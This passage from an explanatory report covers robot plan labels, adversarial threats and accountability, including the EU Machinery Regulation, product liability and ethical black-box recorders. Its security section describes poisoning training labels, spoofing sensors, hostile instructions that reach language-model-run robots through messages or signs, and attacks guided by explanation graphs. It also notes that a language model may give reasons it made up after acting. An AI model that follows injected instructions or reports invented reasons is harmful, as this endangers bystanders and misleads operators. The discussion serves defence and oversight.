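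Alternatively, the robot could send the operator the exact plan over a private channel, so that the operator could notice at once if the robot was at the wrong door. But an intruder who can read the channel every night raises the expected loss from 0.75 to 1.5, and the operator's own movements may also reveal the door. The channel also leaves out other people near the robot, such as a cleaner who needs to know which door the robot will block. An intruder who can send messages on the channel as well as read them can show the operator a false plan.

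Whichever arrangement the operator chooses, the robot should draw only from actions that are each safe on their own. If the arm would tip over a full glass on one of two routes, a robot that takes that route a quarter of the time will still cause a spill every four nights on average.

### False labels, false readings and hostile instructions

An opponent can also corrupt the information a robot plans with. This might take little effort in the dark room example, where the penalty for an unlabelled action keeps the robot from breaking the bulb if α is high enough. False training examples that label this action "darken the room" would remove the penalty. The robot's own model and α would stay the same, so checking them would not reveal the tampering.

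Small training sets are easier to corrupt. In a set of 34 labelled plans, like the one for the rescue robot, one false plan is about 3% of the data. Developers can record who supplied each label and look for people who disagree with everyone else. But a method that sorts labellers into types may mistake a coordinated group of attackers for a type of user with different expectations. A separate limit on harm is a stronger safeguard because it does not depend on the labels, though it only covers harms that someone has listed, such as a broken bulb.

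Altered sensor readings are harder to detect from the plan. A robot with false information about its surroundings can produce a valid plan, label it correctly and give its actual reasons for it, but the plan can still be wrong for the real situation. In the patrol game, a robot that goes to every alarm lets an intruder set off the alarm at the second door and take the goods behind the first. This raises the expected loss from 0.75 to 3, even if the designer chose the probabilities carefully.

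The robot could wait for a second sensor to confirm an alarm before leaving its door. The sensors need to be independent, since one obstacle can block two cameras that share a view. Reports from other robots or cars can also fill gaps, but they give a hostile sender another way to deceive the robot. A confidence score that reflects how often honest detections are correct does not show whether a sender is lying.

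Robots run by language models are also vulnerable because they take instructions in words. A hostile instruction could arrive in a message, in a document the robot reads, or on a sign in front of its camera, and the model may treat it as a command. Trinh and colleagues' robot arm rarely completed its original task when the instruction named the wrong objects, although they were studying the arm's reasoning and did not simulate an attacker.

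A plan checker offers only partial protection, because it rejects impossible plans but accepts a workable plan for a goal that an attacker supplied. A program outside the language model should therefore decide who may set which goals, and enforce the limits on harm. Faithful labels can also help the operator, because the display will change when the robot's task changes. If the label isn't tied to the action, the display could keep showing STORE while the robot does something else.

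### Do explanations help people find and repair unsafe policies?

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, in *xSRL*, presented at the AAMAS conference in 2025, used explanations to look for weaknesses in a learned policy. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The method draws the policy as a graph in which each node stands for a group of similar situations and each arrow for an action. It adds two estimates to each node, the reward the agent can expect from the task and the risk that it will break a safety rule. The test went as follows:

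1. Record 500 runs of the agent and draw the graph.
2. Find the situations in which the estimated risk is above a threshold.
3. Force the agent to take harmful actions in those situations, and draw a new graph.
4. Add a shield that hands control to a separate safety policy whenever the agent's chosen action is too risky.

At a 50% attack rate, the attack reduced the agent's safety by about 72%. Shefin and colleagues tried three ways of making the agent safer, and the attack had little effect with the best of them. This is good evidence for the defence in simulation, but weaker evidence for the explanations, because the study had no comparison with researchers who looked for weak points without the graph.

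Shefin and colleagues also tested whether people understood the explanations. They showed each of 270 participants one of three kinds of explanation and asked what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk estimates for single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph without the estimates | 60.4% | 73.7% |
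| Graph with the estimates (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The estimates added nothing to the graph for unsafe agents, where understanding matters most. Participants also judged which of two agents was safer, and averaged over the three repaired agents, 81% chose correctly with xSRL, 84% with the graph alone and 70% with the estimates alone. But they had watched videos of an agent failing under attack and succeeding after the repair, so many could probably have answered without any explanation. The participants did not repair anything themselves, so the study does not show that explanations enable operators to fix an unsafe robot.

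The explanations were also less accurate during an attack. The graph correctly predicted 63.4% of the agent's actions under normal conditions and 42.8% under attack. Shefin and colleagues report that the risk estimates had an error of less than 33.5%, but in their own results the error was that low in only one of five cases (33.2%) and ranged from 43.1% to 62.8% in the other four. An operator who relied on these estimates could miss a dangerous situation or stop the robot unnecessarily.

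The graph can also help an attacker, since the researchers used it to choose where to attack. A guard robot's operator would have to protect it as carefully as the result of each night's draw.

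## Who answers for a robot's plan

After a robot injures someone, investigators want to know what happened and how to prevent it happening again, while courts and insurers want to know who has to pay. A labelled plan helps establish which task the robot was working on and what its operator saw. It does not show why the robot failed to stop or who could have prevented the accident.

### One collision and its records

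Suppose an operator tells a warehouse robot to put a box on shelf 3. The display shows the task labels COLLECT and STORE and lists the actions, including a drive through aisle B. The operator approves the plan. While the display shows STORE, the robot finds aisle B blocked, takes aisle A instead, and hits a technician who steps out from behind a stack of boxes.

| Record | Entry | Question it answers |
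|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10:02:05, operator asks for the box on shelf 3 | Who gave the robot the job, and what was it? |
| Plan and labels shown | 10:02:07, COLLECT, then STORE through aisle B | What could the operator have known? |
| Approval | 10:02:11, operator approves | Which plan did the operator accept, and how quickly? |
| Actions executed | 10:03:50, robot switches to aisle A | Did the robot follow the approved plan? |
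| Sensor data and safety decisions | Scanner registers an object at 3 m, software treats it as a person at 0.6 m | Did the robot recognise the technician in time? |
| Software version and settings | The night before, a contractor raised the confidence needed to treat an object as a person from 50% to 80% | Was the robot running as the manufacturer had tested it? |

The label STORE is correct for both routes. Someone who saw only the labels and the approval would conclude that the operator had approved the task that ended in the collision, but the action log shows that the operator approved a different route.

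The sensor data show why the robot hit the technician. At a speed v of 1.5 metres per second and a braking deceleration a of 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs a distance of

v² / 2a = 1.5² / (2 · 1.5) = 0.75 metres

to stop. It could not stop from 0.6 metres, but it could easily have stopped from 3. To find out whether the new setting caused the delay, investigators can run the recorded sensor data through the same software with the old setting. If the confidence had already passed 50% at 2 metres, the robot would have stopped in time.

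These records are useful only if the clocks used to timestamp them agree. If the display's clock ran two minutes fast, the operator would seem to have approved the plan after the robot switched aisles. The approval shows that the operator pressed a button four seconds after the plan appeared, but not that they had read it.

Even complete records do not settle who should answer for the collision. It could be the contractor who changed the setting, the manufacturer who made it adjustable, or the warehouse owner who may have asked for fewer unnecessary stops. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives a more optimistic account. In its case study, an autonomous car and another car collide while turning left at a junction, and recorded explanations help investigators work out which car took the wrong action. According to the paper, this also makes it possible to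 determine who is financially responsible. In the warehouse, however, the robot clearly took the wrong action, and any of the three parties could still be responsible.

### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. This device or software module securely stores a robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions so that investigators can study accidents and near misses. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for it.

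*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that the recorder should also store the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", the part of the program that checks actions against ethical rules, so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This is realistic for a program that applies explicit rules. But the internal states of a learned policy are long lists of numbers, and any reasons it outputs may not be what produced the movement. If a learned policy controls the robot, the recorder should keep the inputs and the exact version of the network, so that investigators can rerun it and test what changes its behaviour.

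For a robot with labelled plans, the recorder would also have to store the robot model at the time of planning, the labels displayed, and whether a person, a trained model or a language model supplied them. Without the last entry, investigators could not tell whether a wrong label came from a bad training example or from the robot.

#### Different levels for different people

According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines measurable, testable levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Engineers can use it to assess an existing robot or to specify how transparent a new one must be.

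Each group has its own scale, with levels from 0 to 5. At one level for users, the robot can explain its latest action on request. At the next, it can answer what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Because the scales are separate, a good result for one group is little evidence of a good result for another. For example, a robot that explains every step to its operator but deletes the explanations each night could do well for users and badly for investigators.

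### A staged accident

Researchers have tried out the ethical black box in mock accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse accident that volunteers acted out in Bristol in February 2024. A worker called Paul wears a powered exoskeleton that helps him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his co-worker Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work without a supervisor, and a box falls on his face.

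The witnesses disagreed. Mike accused Paul of using the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him, which Paul denied. Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding when the box fell. The senior manager thought Paul had been upset and had probably made a wrong movement. Two other volunteers, who had not seen the accident, interviewed everyone and examined the recorder's data. The recorder stored 12 values per second, including muscle signals and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow joint.

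All the values dropped to zero at the moment of Paul's accident. The investigators concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, which supported Paul's account against the manager's. They also found that Paul had broken safety rules by carrying on alone. They were less sure whether Paul had pushed Mike in the scuffle. The data showed no arm movement, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing muscle signals. Their recommendations included a fail-safe to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

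This is good evidence that a recorder can settle a dispute in which a manager suspects a worker's mistake. It is weaker evidence about real investigations. The researchers had planned the power cut, so the main cause was simple and left an obvious trace. The exercise also did not test whether task labels help investigators, because an exoskeleton follows its wearer's muscles and does not make plans.

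The recording rate matters too. The warehouse robot covered the distance between 3 metres and 0.6 metres in 1.6 seconds. A recorder that stored data once per second would have only one or two readings in that time, which may be too few to show when the robot should have recognised the technician.

### When the operator takes the blame

Without the recorder, Paul might have taken the blame for a power failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for it, which protects the technology.

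Memex's *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. US safety investigators found from the car's data that its software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never classified her as one. They also found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and they criticised Uber's safety management. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case shows how a person's mistake can have more serious legal consequences than the faults of the system around them.

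#### Does showing the plan give real control?

Companies often keep a "human in the loop" so that a person can overrule the machine. *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, from the University of Miami School of Law, describes her view that shared control is more complicated in practice, especially for accountability.

A plan display can give an operator more control than the Uber driver had, because it shows the robot's planned actions before the robot moves. It is fair to hold an operator who approved the plan partly responsible for a broken bulb if the display showed "break the bulb", but not if it showed only "darken the room".

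The opposing argument is that approval mainly makes a person answerable for the plan. Suppose one operator supervises ten robots, and each produces a new plan every five minutes. The operator has at most 30 seconds to review each plan, even with no other duties. People also tend to trust flawed plans about as readily as correct ones. A company that knows this and still counts every approval as a safety check is shifting blame to the operator without reducing the risk.

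Either argument can be right, depending on the workplace, and the records can help decide between them. They show whether the harmful action was on the display, how long the operator had to decide, and whether the robot kept to the plan. In the warehouse, approving the plan gave the operator no control over the collision, because the robot changed its route without further approval and the display did not show the new setting. A company could also test its operators by adding plans with known faults to the approval queue and preventing the robots from carrying them out. If operators reject only one in ten of these plans, their approval is a weak safeguard.

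*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, want the companies that design, make and deploy such machines to be held responsible, not workers. This is a sensible starting point, since those companies decide what the machine records and what the operator can change. But it needs exceptions, because otherwise it would excuse an operator who ignored a clear warning.

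### What European law requires

In early December 2026, the European Union has adopted most of the relevant rules, but several do not apply yet.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force and moves machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules for high-risk systems |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for member states to adopt the new product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after this date |
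| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in products such as those still covered directly, and equivalent rules for machinery must apply by this date |

#### A duty to communicate the plan

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, comes closest to requiring a labelled plan. Its Annex III requires manufacturers to adapt certain machines, where relevant, so that each communicates its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why".

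The duty covers machines whose behaviour or logic is meant to evolve, fully or partly, and that work with varying levels of autonomy, so a robot with a fixed symbolic planner may fall outside it. Manufacturers owe the duty to operators, including people who install, clean or repair the machine, but not to everyone nearby. If the technician in aisle A was working on something else, this clause did not require the robot to tell her anything.

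A display that reads "STORE: driving to shelf 3 to put the box away" gives an action and a reason, so it could satisfy the wording. But the clause contains no test of whether that reason produced the action. A language model could add a plausible reason afterwards, and operators would still find the display comprehensible. A regulator might reply that an invented reason does not explain why the robot acts. Courts have not had to settle this, because the duty does not yet apply.

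The clause also belongs to a list of ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It does not require the robot to store what it displayed, so a manufacturer could comply and still leave investigators without a record of what the operator saw.

#### A duty to record safety decisions

Annex III separately requires the control system of a machine with evolving behaviour to be able to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year. Control systems must keep a log of interventions and of uploaded safety software for five years after each upload. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration.

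For the warehouse robot, these duties would probably cover the late decision to brake and the contractor's change, but not the goal, the labels or the operator's approval, because a task planner is not normally a safety system. An investigator might learn why the robot braked too late but not whether the operator had approved its route.

The one-year and five-year logs are kept only to show a national authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine complies with Annex III. The Regulation does not give an injured person a right to see them.

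Other parts of Annex III are also relevant to who is at fault. Manufacturers must prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could create a hazard. Since the Regulation counts people who adjust or maintain a machine as operators, the manufacturer may have to explain why the contractor could raise the threshold to 80%. Manufacturers must also design control systems so that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. Approving a plan after four seconds without reading it is an error most designers could foresee. The emergency stop must be a backup to other safeguards, so a manufacturer cannot rely on the operator's stop button alone.

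The Regulation does not cover road vehicles, machines made for the military or police, or research machines used temporarily in laboratories. It also excludes many household appliances, so a robot vacuum may fall under other rules.

#### The AI Act after the Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to AI safety components in machines. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that offer a consistent level of protection. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as automatic logs, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

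Ståhl and Romani fear that the transfer will weaken these safeguards and leave workers waiting until 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the change in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) as a reorganisation of duties whose effect will depend on the Commission's text. The date alone is a weak objection, because the AI Act's rules for AI in other products also start on 2 August 2028, but the uncertainty about what the text will contain is more serious. Until the Commission acts, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act, but as Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard cannot create a protection that the law lacks.

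The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If an operator uses plan labels to decide whether to stop the robot, a wrong label can lead to an injury. The program that writes those labels should then count as a safety component, though a manufacturer might argue that it only assists the user.

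#### Compensation for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates the rules on compensation for defective products, including software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it will cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a robot that the warehouse has used since 2025 stays under the old rules. Member states must adopt their national laws by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

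A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A plan's explicability depends on what people actually expect, so a robot that tips over a glass to put a cup where the user expects it may have an explicable plan and still be defective.

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Once the claim is plausible, courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and to present it in an understandable form. A labelled plan could make a long log readable for a judge, but it cannot replace the log, because the label STORE does not record the changed threshold.

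Mondaq's *Defective by Design* lists three situations in which a court presumes a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

- The manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that type of harm.
- An obvious malfunction causes the damage during normal use.

If the robot's manufacturer withheld the braking data, the first presumption would help the technician. A missing plan display is less likely to trigger the second, because the duty to communicate planned actions is meant to reduce strain on operators. It is debatable whether that duty also covers collisions with other people.

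The time limits are also poorly matched. An injured person generally has three years to bring a claim, from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for only one year. If a claimant waits until the second year, the manufacturer may have routinely deleted the data, and it is unclear whether a court would treat that as a refusal to disclose. Owners and manufacturers should therefore save the records as soon as an accident happens.

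The Directive applies to manufacturers and certain other businesses, such as importers. Whether the operator or the employer was negligent remains a question for national law.

### Rules in the United Kingdom

Great Britain has dealt with the operator's position more directly, though only for road vehicles and not for warehouse robots. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving vehicle drives. A person who sits ready to take over is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. The immunity ends if the vehicle signals them to take over and they do not do so in the time allowed. This addresses the moral crumple zone by setting in advance when responsibility passes to the person.

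Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom but applies many EU rules on goods, including those on machinery. A manufacturer that sells the same robot in Belfast and Birmingham may therefore have to meet different duties in each city. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) summarised the Digital Omnibus in a document dated 31 July, a week after the text was published.

The Automated Vehicles Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame. A similar arrangement for workplace robots could make it easier for operators to admit approving a plan without reading it, something no log can show.
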